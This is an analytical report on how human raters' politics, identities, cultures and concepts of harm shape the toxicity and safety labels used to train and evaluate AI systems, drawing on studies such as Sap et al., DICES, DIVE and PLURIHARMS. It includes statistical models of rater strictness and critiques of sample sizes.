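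Raters can also drop out because the work upsets them, which would probably leave a pool with narrower concepts of harm. In the film-clip study, people with broader concepts of trauma had stronger negative reactions to disturbing material, so they may be more likely to decline violent or abusive content. But people who think online abuse is a serious problem might be more willing to put up with the work. None of the studies described here measured the breadth of raters' concepts and then recorded who left.

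Recruiting by ideology is the most direct way to correct a sample's liberal lean. For *Religious affiliation seldom seems to influence hiring or competence ratings*, researchers recruited Americans on Prolific in equal thirds of liberals, moderates and conservatives, because liberals are heavily over-represented there. The final sample of 456 was almost exactly balanced. This doesn't always work, because too few conservatives may respond. For *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), researchers restricted an MTurk survey to self-described conservatives to make up a shortfall, but responses stalled while conservatives were still well outnumbered by liberals.

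OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors for InstructGPT based on demographic criteria. Partly for this reason, it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify.

A balanced pool may still be unusual in ways its recruiters didn't measure. Conservatives who sign up for Prolific, for example, may differ from other conservatives. Pauketat and colleagues found that their Prolific participants had less moral concern for AI than the national panels did. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of that gap. But quotas seem to help overall. In the comparison of nine online samples, those with demographic quotas were also more representative in their attitudes, though their answers were often of lower quality.

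### The disclosure gap

For most harm datasets, outsiders can't check who the raters were. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo looked for safety datasets that report both raters' demographics, such as age and gender, and geographic information, such as country of birth, in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). They found 1,062 candidate records by following citations from well-known datasets and searching the proceedings of major conferences, but only eight datasets qualified.

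A fairly thorough search found very few datasets that could be used to study how raters' backgrounds and countries jointly affect harm labels. This doesn't mean that more than 99 percent of safety datasets lack the information, because the search terms were broad and many of the records were probably not safety datasets.

All eight datasets record age and gender, and six record ethnicity, but Saakyan and colleagues don't list politics among the demographic attributes for any of them. In one dataset, 97 percent of the raters came from a single cultural zone, meaning a group of countries with similar values and history. Reported nationality can also be unreliable, because workers with more than one nationality may report whichever earns them the most.

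When researchers don't collect this information, they sometimes use figures for the whole platform instead. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which 75 percent of MTurk workers were American and 16 percent Indian. Such figures are weak evidence of who did a particular task, especially when a few workers may have done most of it.

Asking raters directly about their concepts of harm would be more informative than recording their demographics, which only weakly predict how broadly they define harm. A short questionnaire of twelve stories like those in the Harm Concept Breadth Scale would be enough to compare the averages of large pools of raters, though not to judge individual raters with much confidence.

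## Which raters call which content harmful

No published study seems to have compared raters' scores on the Harm Concept Breadth Scale with the labels they assigned. The evidence on how raters differ comes from studies that recorded their politics, beliefs and backgrounds. Sap and colleagues came closest to measuring breadth, because they also asked raters how much harm they think hate speech does. In their study, conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals to racist posts and higher ratings to swearing, so neither group was consistently stricter.

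### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

The first of Sap and colleagues' two studies used 15 social media posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearing that insulted nobody, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. No post combined these features, so the researchers could separate reactions to prejudice, dialect and swearing.

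The 641 raters said how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers didn't define these words, so raters used their own sense of them. The offensiveness score averages the first two answers, so half of it is a guess about other people, but this probably matters little because the two answers correlated at 0.75 for the racist posts. The table shows how raters' traits correlated with their average ratings.

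| Trait | Racist posts, rated offensive | Racist posts, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | not significant |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
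| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.11 |

Raters' political views account for about 14 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings for the racist posts, but only about 3 percent for swearing. This is a rater-by-content interaction, meaning a difference between raters that changes size or direction with the kind of content. Both figures may be too high for an ordinary rater pool, because the researchers deliberately recruited liberals and conservatives. Only about 12 percent of their raters were neither, and a correlation tends to be larger when a sample has few people in the middle.

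Women rated the racist posts 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did, which is about the same as the gap between American women and men on the HCBS. Black raters also rated these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

None of the traits predicted how offensive raters found the dialect posts. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), and conservatives showed a similar tendency that was not quite statistically significant. Black and white raters found the posts about equally offensive, which the researchers hadn't expected.

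The second study was closer to the way developers usually build a dataset. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing collections and gathered 3,171 ratings from 173 people. These raters answered one question about each attitude instead of a full questionnaire. Those with more racist beliefs again gave racist posts lower ratings, but politics and empathy no longer had a significant effect. The study had about a quarter as many raters as the first and measured their attitudes more crudely, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

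Conservatives in the second study rated the dialect posts as more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). But unlike the posts in the first study, these could also contain swearing or slurs, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to the vulgar words. The evidence that they object to the dialect itself is weak, because politics had no significant effect on offensiveness ratings when the posts contained no vulgar words.

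Conservatives were especially likely to give high racism ratings to dialect posts containing a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly term (a coefficient of 0.47). Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters consider any mention of race racist. If so, these raters' concept of racism is broader in that it includes friendly uses of a word, but narrower in that it excludes a stated preference against Black doctors. Harper and colleagues also found that each side had broader concepts of some things, but their survey used separate categories for the left and the right, whereas both differences here concern racism.

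### Belief that hate speech does harm

Sap and colleagues measured belief in the harm of hate speech with three statements, including "Offensive language is harmful to minorities." The statements are about damage rather than what a category includes, so the scale is more like the Words Can Harm Scale than the HCBS. Of the measures these raters completed, this scale is still the closest to concept breadth, and it predicted their offensiveness ratings of racist posts better than politics or empathy did.

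Liberals were much more likely to believe that hate speech does harm (a correlation of 0.57), but the correlations in the paper can be used to separate this belief from politics. Among raters with the same politics, the belief still correlates with offensiveness ratings at about 0.31. Among raters who hold the belief equally strongly, conservatism correlates with those ratings at only about −0.16. A developer who wants to predict how someone will label racist posts would therefore learn more by asking about this belief than about politics.

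But the belief in harm correlates even more strongly with racist beliefs (−0.71), which the researchers measured with statements such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States." Among raters who agree equally with those statements, the correlation between the belief in harm and offensiveness ratings falls to about 0.14. Much of raters' apparent sensitivity to harmful speech may therefore reflect their views on whether minorities face discrimination.

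The results for swearing also suggest that the scale measures concern for minorities, who appear in all three of its statements. People with a broad concept of harmful speech in general should have found both racism and swearing more offensive, but those who believed in the harm of hate speech were no more offended by swearing than anyone else. The HCBS covers more than prejudice, so it might better predict ratings across different kinds of content, but it might predict ratings of racist posts less well than questions about racism would.

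### Requests to a chatbot

People who rate content for AI developers often judge chatbot conversations instead of social media posts. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied requests to chatbots. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 versions, favoring borderline cases and covering 16 kinds of risk, including crime, self-harm, sexual content, privacy and hate.

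One hundred Americans recruited on Prolific rated all 150 requests, giving 15,000 ratings. They imagined that an AI assistant had answered each request helpfully and accurately, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. Asking about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and asking how to traffic children across borders marked the top. The raters relied on their own values to rate requests between these points.

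Liberal, male and more educated raters tended to give lower ratings. Raters who used social media more often or had encountered more abusive content online tended to give higher ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect on their own. The researchers also gave the raters questionnaires on moral foundations, personal values and empathy, and reduced the answers to three broad factors.

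Liberals seem to have given lower ratings, a surprising result that depends on how the paper coded politics. The appendix says that higher numbers mean more liberal, and two other correlations in the paper fit this, because people with higher numbers were less religious and less likely to be straight. The paper also says that the women in the sample were more liberal, when by its own coding the men were, but this is probably a slip in describing that one correlation.

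Together, the raters' traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding combinations of traits, such as politics together with experience of online abuse, raised this to 6.9 percent. The features of the requests explained 27.3 percent. Li and colleagues point out that some of this difference is due to the study's design. The requests ranged from nearly harmless to plainly dangerous, so most of the variation was bound to come from them.

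Even the 2.3 percent may be due in large part to chance. The model that produced it adjusts for differences between requests but not for other differences between raters, so it treats one person's 150 ratings as 150 separate pieces of evidence about, for example, the effect of education. But only 100 people provide that evidence. Ten traits unrelated to the ratings would typically account for about a tenth of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation in the ratings, chance alone would produce a figure of about 2 percent. The finding that liberals gave lower ratings therefore needs repeating with more raters.

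If the finding holds up, it need not conflict with liberals' higher scores on the HCBS, partly because the questions differ. In the prejudice stories, participants judge whether something that has already happened belongs in a category. Li and colleagues asked raters what harm would follow if a chatbot gave someone information, which also depends on who is likely to be asking and what they would do with the answer. One of the most divisive requests was for the objects that the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Two raters could agree on what self-harm is and how serious it is, yet rate this request differently because one imagines a researcher asking and the other a teenager in danger.

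The requests also differ in content from the HCBS stories. Liberals' concepts are most clearly broader for prejudice, but hate and discrimination are only two of the 16 kinds of risk, and many of the others involve crime, security or fraud. Raters as a whole gave higher ratings to requests that involved immediate physical danger than to those where the likely harm was psychological or social, as it is in most of the HCBS stories. A broad concept of bullying or trauma might therefore have little effect on how someone rates a question about buying guns.

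A third difference is that the statistical model compares liberals and conservatives with similar values, empathy and backgrounds. Much of the link between liberalism and broad concepts of harm comes through liberals' greater moral focus on harm, so this comparison removes at least part of that link. Liberals could give lower ratings than conservatives with the same values, but similar or higher ratings than conservatives overall.

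Some traits also mattered more for particular kinds of request. Liberals' ratings rose more than conservatives' when a request involved harm to children. Religious raters and those who gave more weight to power and authority reacted more strongly to sexual content. Older people gave relatively less weight to psychological harm, which fits survey findings that they define mental illness slightly more narrowly. All these effects were tiny. In the largest, the rating rose by an extra 0.036 standard deviations when the rater's weight on authority and the request's sexual content were both one standard deviation above average.

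### Members of the targeted group

Raters who belong to the group a comment is about can also label it differently from other raters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, producing 382,500 annotations. Two thirds of the comments were chosen because they mentioned one of the two groups.

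The raters decided whether each comment was toxic, which the instructions defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They also checked for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The table gives each group's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool, so a figure above 1 means the group applied the label more readily. The last two columns show how often the average ratings differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale for toxicity and a three-point scale for the others.

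| Label | Odds, LGBTQ pool | Odds, African American pool | Large gap, LGBTQ and control | Large gap, African American and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The overall differences are small. Even the largest, 1.40 for threats, means that if the control pool called 1 percent of comments threats, the African American pool would call about 1.4 percent threats. But disagreements on individual comments went in both directions, so they partly cancel out in these averages. About one comment in eight had a large gap in its toxicity ratings, and the pools gave opposite verdicts on some of these.

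One commenter wrote that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was Black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called the comment toxic, but none of the control raters did. Another comment was a sarcastic prediction that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill instead of a terrorist because he was white. All the control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. Four of the five control raters also called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did.

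Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the widest gaps, so they aren't typical. With only five raters per pool, two pools drawn from the same population would also disagree sharply on some comments by chance, and the researchers had no second control pool to measure how often. They found that 71 percent of the comments with large gaps in toxicity ratings mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49 percent of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This suggests that raters' identities affect their ratings, although comments about race or sexuality may be harder for anyone to judge.

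A later study, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), found that people outside a group were often stricter than its members when rating content about it. In the study, 828 Americans on Prolific rated 6,822 items about eight groups, with three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rating each item. The two sides disagreed about whether an item was toxic in 27.5 percent of cases, and in most of those the outsiders called it toxic. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. For posts about Muslims, Latinos and Mexicans, the disagreements were more evenly split between posts that only outsiders called toxic and posts that only members did.

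Suvarna and colleagues asked raters whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Members of the group could answer from experience, but outsiders had to guess, and those unsure whether a remark would hurt might have chosen the higher rating to be safe. Prolific's liberal lean may also have raised these ratings, since liberals tend to see such groups as especially vulnerable. Unlike the news comments in Goyal and colleagues' study, the posts were written by a language model, and many were harmless.

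The two studies' results are consistent if outsiders react to the mention of a group, while members pay more attention to what the comment says about it. Outsiders would then flag harmless or sarcastic remarks and miss some subtle attacks. This would also explain why Black raters were slightly stricter in Sap and colleagues' first study, in which every post that mentioned Black people was hostile to them. The explanation still needs a direct test, and it would also have to account for the posts about Asians, where outsiders more often missed harm than overstated it.

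*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which rater traits were linked to sharply divided labels in several datasets of toxic and hateful content. Ethnicity was linked to them in every dataset except Sap and colleagues', and the ratings of African Americans stood out. The findings on gender are less consistent. Women were stricter than men in Sap and colleagues' first study, but Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research on Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings on average.

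### Republicans, Democrats and hate speech

Conservatives can also label more content as hate speech than liberals do. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected posts on X about the 2024 American presidential election and had Mechanical Turk workers label 1,000 of them. Raters further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14) and slightly less likely to call a post speculation.

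Their definition of hate speech probably contributed to this. It included false statements that damage a person's reputation, so a lie about a politician could count even if it had nothing to do with race, religion or sexuality. A Republican who believed a post contained a lie about Donald Trump could reasonably have labeled it hate speech. The paper doesn't show which posts the conservative raters flagged, so this explanation is a guess.

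The sample is also too small to show much about Republicans. Only 34 people labeled the posts. Three were Republicans, and six described themselves as conservative or very conservative. There were many labels, because each person labeled about 88 posts on average, but a single unusually strict conservative could still have produced much of the correlation. The result is best taken as an example of how a definition and a topic might reverse the usual pattern.

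When the targets are racial or religious groups, Republicans and Democrats largely agree about which hate speech is worst. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, showed 3,357 American adults descriptions of hostile posts and asked whether they would remove them if they ran the platform. The descriptions varied the target, the severity of the language, and the party and position of the person posting. Members of both parties were more likely to remove posts against Black or Jewish people, though the researchers had expected Republicans to prioritize removing posts against white people. Both were also more likely to remove posts with more severe language, and neither was more likely to remove a post because it came from a member of the other party.

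The main exception was speech against Palestinians. Democrats were more likely to remove it than speech against white people, whereas Republicans treated the two about the same. The survey took place in December 2023, two months into the war between Israel and Hamas, which may have affected these answers.

Republicans and Democrats differed far more in how much they would remove. Democrats were generally 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove a post, including posts against white people, and the gap reached 25 points for dehumanizing language. In an AI dataset, a difference like this would show up as some raters being stricter than others, so it would affect yes/no labels much more than pairwise comparisons.

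Solomon and colleagues' results on removing posts could exaggerate how much the parties differ over what is hateful, because someone may find a post vile and still think platforms should leave it up. But the two judgments do seem related. In Sap and colleagues' first study, people who supported freedom for offensive speech also found racist posts less offensive and less racist.

*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey in which 2,622 Germans and Americans rated how hateful they found invented posts that varied in target, wording and severity. The ratings depended most on what a post said and how extreme it was. Only 2 percent of the American ratings called "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful, compared with 83 percent for "Women should be killed". The German figures were 5 and 87 percent.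 When posts differ this much in hatefulness, people with quite different thresholds will still put most of them in the same order.

Unlike Solomon and colleagues, Munzert and colleagues found signs that people favored their own political side. The choice of targets may explain the difference. Munzert and colleagues included attacks on political groups, such as liberals, while Solomon and colleagues included only attacks on racial, ethnic and religious groups. People who support different parties may agree that a racist post is hateful, but be quicker to see hate in an attack on their own party. That would also fit the election posts, many of which were presumably about politicians.

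Raters from both parties often agree even on political content. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) analyzed offensiveness labels for 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. One comment proposed sending Trump and his sons to Iran, and 83 percent of the raters in each party called it offensive. Another insulted Democrats over abortion and Covid deaths. It offended 78 percent of the Republicans who rated it but only 66 percent of the Democrats, the reverse of what party loyalty would predict. These are selected examples, and few people rated each comment.

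Across all the comments, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Democrats scored 0.18 with one another and Republicans scored 0.14, while each group scored 0.15 with everyone else. Agreement was somewhat higher in a sample of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, but Republicans again agreed less with one another (0.19) than with other raters (0.24). A developer who adds one or two Republicans to a small pool therefore can't count on them to label comments as other Republicans would.

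## How much of raters' disagreement demographics explain

In the broadest comparison so far, age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5 percent of the differences in how strict raters are. But that figure is an average over all the content in a dataset, and groups that differ little on average can still disagree sharply about particular items.

### Separating strict raters from harmful items

Someone's ratings may be high because the person is strict or because the items really were harmful. A multilevel model estimates both at once. In the version that Saakyan and colleagues used for numerical ratings, the rating that rater *i* gives to item *j* is

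H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here β₀ is the average rating, u_i is the rater's strictness, v_j is the item's severity and ε_ij is the residual, the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain. Suppose ratings average 3 on a five-point scale, Ana usually rates things 0.5 points higher than other people, and a certain threat usually gets 1 point more than other items. The model predicts that Ana will give the threat 4.5. If she gives it 4, the residual is −0.5.

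To test whether demographics matter, researchers add a term for each trait:

H_ij = β₀ + β_A(age) + β_G(gender) + β_E(ethnicity) + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Now u_i covers only the strictness that the traits don't account for, so it should vary less from rater to rater. The percentage drop in its variance is the share of rater variance that the traits explain. Here is an invented example with four raters.

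| Rater | Strictness | Average for the rater's gender | Strictness left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Beth | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Carl | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Dev | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The variance is the average of the squared values, which is 0.17 for strictness and 0.16 for what is left after accounting for gender. Gender therefore explains 0.01 / 0.17, or about 6 percent, of the rater variance. The women are on average 0.2 points stricter than the men, but Ana is 0.8 points stricter than Beth.

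### Results from eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues fitted these models to the eight safety datasets they found that record both raters' demographics and where the raters come from. They also fitted a model with each rater's cultural zone in place of demographics. The table shows how much adding demographics or cultural zone reduced the rater variance.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Demographics | Cultural zone |
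|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Other people's chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
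| CREHate | Toxic comments | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

The cultural average depends heavily on the CulturalFrames dataset and would be about 3.2 percent without it. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged their own set of items, so it is hard to tell whether the raters were stricter or the items were harsher. Culture does explain some variance that demographics don't. Adding it to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the remaining rater variance by another 4.64 percent on average. Together, demographics and culture explain about a tenth of the differences in strictness.

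If one trait that divides raters into two equal groups explained 5 percent of the variance, the groups' averages would differ by about 0.45 standard deviations. A randomly chosen member of the stricter group would be stricter than a randomly chosen member of the other group 63 percent of the time.

These figures don't include politics or moral values, the traits most closely linked to harm-concept breadth among Americans. They also cover only raters' overall strictness, because the model has no rater-by-content interaction term. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives were more lenient than liberals on racist posts but stricter on swearing. In a dataset with the right mix of the two, these differences would cancel out, and politics would explain none of the variation in overall strictness.

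### Items that only one cultural group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items developers would label safe if they left out raters from one part of the world. They divided countries into four groups by whether people there hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they put more weight on survival (economic and physical security) or on self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if, more likely than not, a majority in one group would find it unsafe while majorities in the other three would find it safe.

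About 10 percent of items met this definition in most of the six datasets the researchers could analyze. All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values objected to one comment attacking the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Another comment praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries.

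The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate. The method included groups with as few as three raters. If two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none of three in the only other group do, the method gives a 64 percent probability that the groups really differ in this way, which is enough to classify the item as culturally sensitive. Chance will produce some such cases, especially among items that divide everyone about equally. When the researchers required a probability above 70 percent, the share fell to about 3 percent. The 10 percent figure is also a share of all the items they analyzed, although their conclusion describes it as a share of unsafe items.

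Some culturally sensitive items may also reflect differences in strictness rather than in what people consider harmful. In DIVE, DICES-990 and D3, about two thirds of these items were ones that only raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries found unsafe. If those raters are stricter about everything, they will be the only group to object to many borderline items, even if all four groups rank the items in the same order of harmfulness.

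### Chatbot conversations and combined traits

Most datasets have only three to five raters per item, too few to compare demographic groups on a single item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more raters per item. For one part of the dataset, DICES-350, the researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Everyone judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 verdicts on every conversation. The other part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 people from a pool of 173 raters in the US and India.

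*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) used multilevel models that included both raters' strictness and the severity of the conversations. Estimates from a model without demographics imply that strictness accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in safety ratings, and severity for about a third. The model left the rest unexplained. If demographics explain 5 percent of the variation in strictness, they explain only about 1.5 percent of all the variation in ratings like these, close to the 2.3 percent that Li and colleagues found for raters' traits.

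Homan and colleagues report a marginal R² of 0.28 for a model with race, gender, age and education, but this figure isn't comparable with the 5 percent. The model also includes the batch each conversation came from, and the measure probably leaves differences in how strict individual raters are out of the total variance.

The researchers focused mainly on combinations of traits. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but East Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely to. Younger raters of most backgrounds also found more conversations unsafe, which fits the surveys, where younger people had slightly broader concepts of harm.

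Adding combinations of traits barely improved the model's predictions, and some combinations include very few people. The dataset has only 24 East Asian raters and 10 Indigenous raters before they are divided by gender or education. The model estimates that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were about three times as likely as comparable white raters to call content unsafe, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times. Such findings are best treated as hypotheses to test in a larger sample.

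Groups can differ widely on a single conversation. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and a few of the 350 conversations would show gaps this wide by chance. Still, the history of racist violence could plausibly lead Black raters to react differently here even if they are no stricter in general.

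### AI-generated images

A larger study also found differences that were small on average but larger for certain content. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset by recruiting 637 raters from 30 demographic groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image an AI model produced from it, giving nearly 32,000 ratings. They rated how harmful each pair seemed to them and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

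Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. This doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because the researchers deliberately favored pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. DIVE is therefore useful for finding group differences but poorly suited to estimating how often they occur in ordinary data.

When raters were compared in pairs, the differences between demographic groups were small. A woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher harm rating than a man, and a Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving a higher one than a white rater, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The youngest raters had only a 50.3 percent chance of giving a higher rating than the oldest. When raters guessed what others would find harmful, the figures for gender and race fell to 52 and 53 percent, so asking raters to predict other people's reactions may hide some of the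 differences between groups.

Raters who shared certain combinations of traits had more similar views. The youngest Black raters agreed with each other 39 percent more than they agreed with everyone else. For the youngest raters as a whole, the difference was only 4 percent.

To see how much this would affect safety decisions, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small pools. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the pairs that the group usually flagged as unsafe and the others usually passed. Of the 450 pairs involving bias, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the others passed, or about 6 percent. Women flagged between 9 and 14 pairs that men passed in each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit images).

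### Group averages and individual raters

Even with these differences, demographics are not a good guide to an individual's judgments. Assuming that a person thinks like the average member of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict how individual raters label toxic content. They started with a model that learns to predict each rater's labels and added components for demographic groups. The predictions did not improve significantly.

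Other information about raters can be more useful than demographics for predicting their ratings. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) used the large collection of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They gave several AI models different information about a rater and measured how far the predicted ratings were from the real ones on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average errors of their most accurate model.

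| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.75 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.71 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.70 |
| Comment and the rater's other ratings | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.61 |

Demographics here included politics and religion but reduced the error by only about 5 percent. The rater's other ratings reduced it by 12 percent, even though each person had rated only 20 comments. The survey questions included whether people thought toxic content was a problem, which is closer to their concept of harm than their age or race is. When the model already had the survey answers and other ratings, adding demographics reduced the error by 0.08, from 0.69 to 0.61, but the reduction was only 0.01 in the other three models. Demographics therefore seem to add little once a developer knows a rater's attitudes and other ratings.

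Moral values may also predict raters' labels better than demographics do. Saakyan and colleagues cite research by the team behind the D3 dataset that found this. The finding fits the surveys of harm-concept breadth, where harm-based morality had the strongest link with broad concepts. But values take longer to measure than age or gender, and Saakyan and colleagues still consider demographics a useful substitute when a developer can't measure values.

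*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) asked 550 raters to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to spend savings on retirement or on a year of travel. On average, raters of different ages, genders and nationalities were about equally likely to choose the more empathetic, assertive or impulsive action. This is limited evidence that demographics explain little of the disagreement about harm, because most of the raters were from the US and the UK, and the dilemmas were about giving advice rather than judging harm. Groups could also have differed in opposite directions on different dilemmas, and those differences would cancel out in the averages.

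Some models do predict ratings well with the help of demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model whose parts can specialize in different demographic groups. On the same Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments, it made smaller errors than all the models it was compared with, for every demographic group. It did worse than one of them on DICES-350, where demographics had little influence on the ratings. Some of the other models also used demographics, so the comparison shows that this design uses the information better, but not how much the information itself improves predictions.

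The dispute is partly about what developers want to predict. Demographics are little help in predicting how a particular woman will rate a particular comment, but they can still help a developer who hires hundreds of raters predict the average rating. Similarly, traits only weakly related to how broadly a person defines harm can help predict a group's average breadth.

### Carelessness, strictness and different concepts

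Two raters may disagree because one is careless, one is stricter, or they have different concepts of harm. The invented ratings below show how to tell these causes apart. Five people rate two posts, one racist and one with swearing, on a scale from 1 to 5, and rate both again a week later.

| Rater | Racist post (first, second) | Swearing (first, second) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
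| Omar | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Lena | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Nina | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 3 |
| Tom | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3 |

Mei is stricter than Omar by 2 points on both posts. Lena and Nina have opposite views about which post is harmful, and Tom is answering at random. The basic multilevel model fits Mei and Omar perfectly, but it gives Lena, Nina and Tom the same strictness, 0, and puts everything else about them in the residual. Telling them apart takes another term:

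H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + w_ic + ε_ij

Here w_ic is how much more harmful rater *i* finds content of kind *c* than usual. Lena's value is +2 for racism and −2 for swearing, and Nina's values are the reverse. Tom's ratings average 3 for each post, so his value is 0 for both kinds and only his answers stay in the residual.

Real raters are often inconsistent too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Two people this inconsistent would also disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, even if their concepts and strictness were identical. Not all of this inconsistency is carelessness, since an attentive person may be undecided about a borderline case.

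Removing careless raters can also remove people with unusual concepts of harm. Aroyo and colleagues dropped raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but someone with a very narrow concept might honestly call every conversation safe. Their checks removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, but inspected those raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

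*DisaBench* (2026), a test of how AI models treat disability, offers an almost pure example of raters differing in strictness. Its four raters' median harm ratings for a set of prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). This hardly shows that they agreed about individual prompts, because averaging over a category hides those disagreements. When they labeled AI responses as harmful or safe, pairs of raters agreed only modestly more than chance (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

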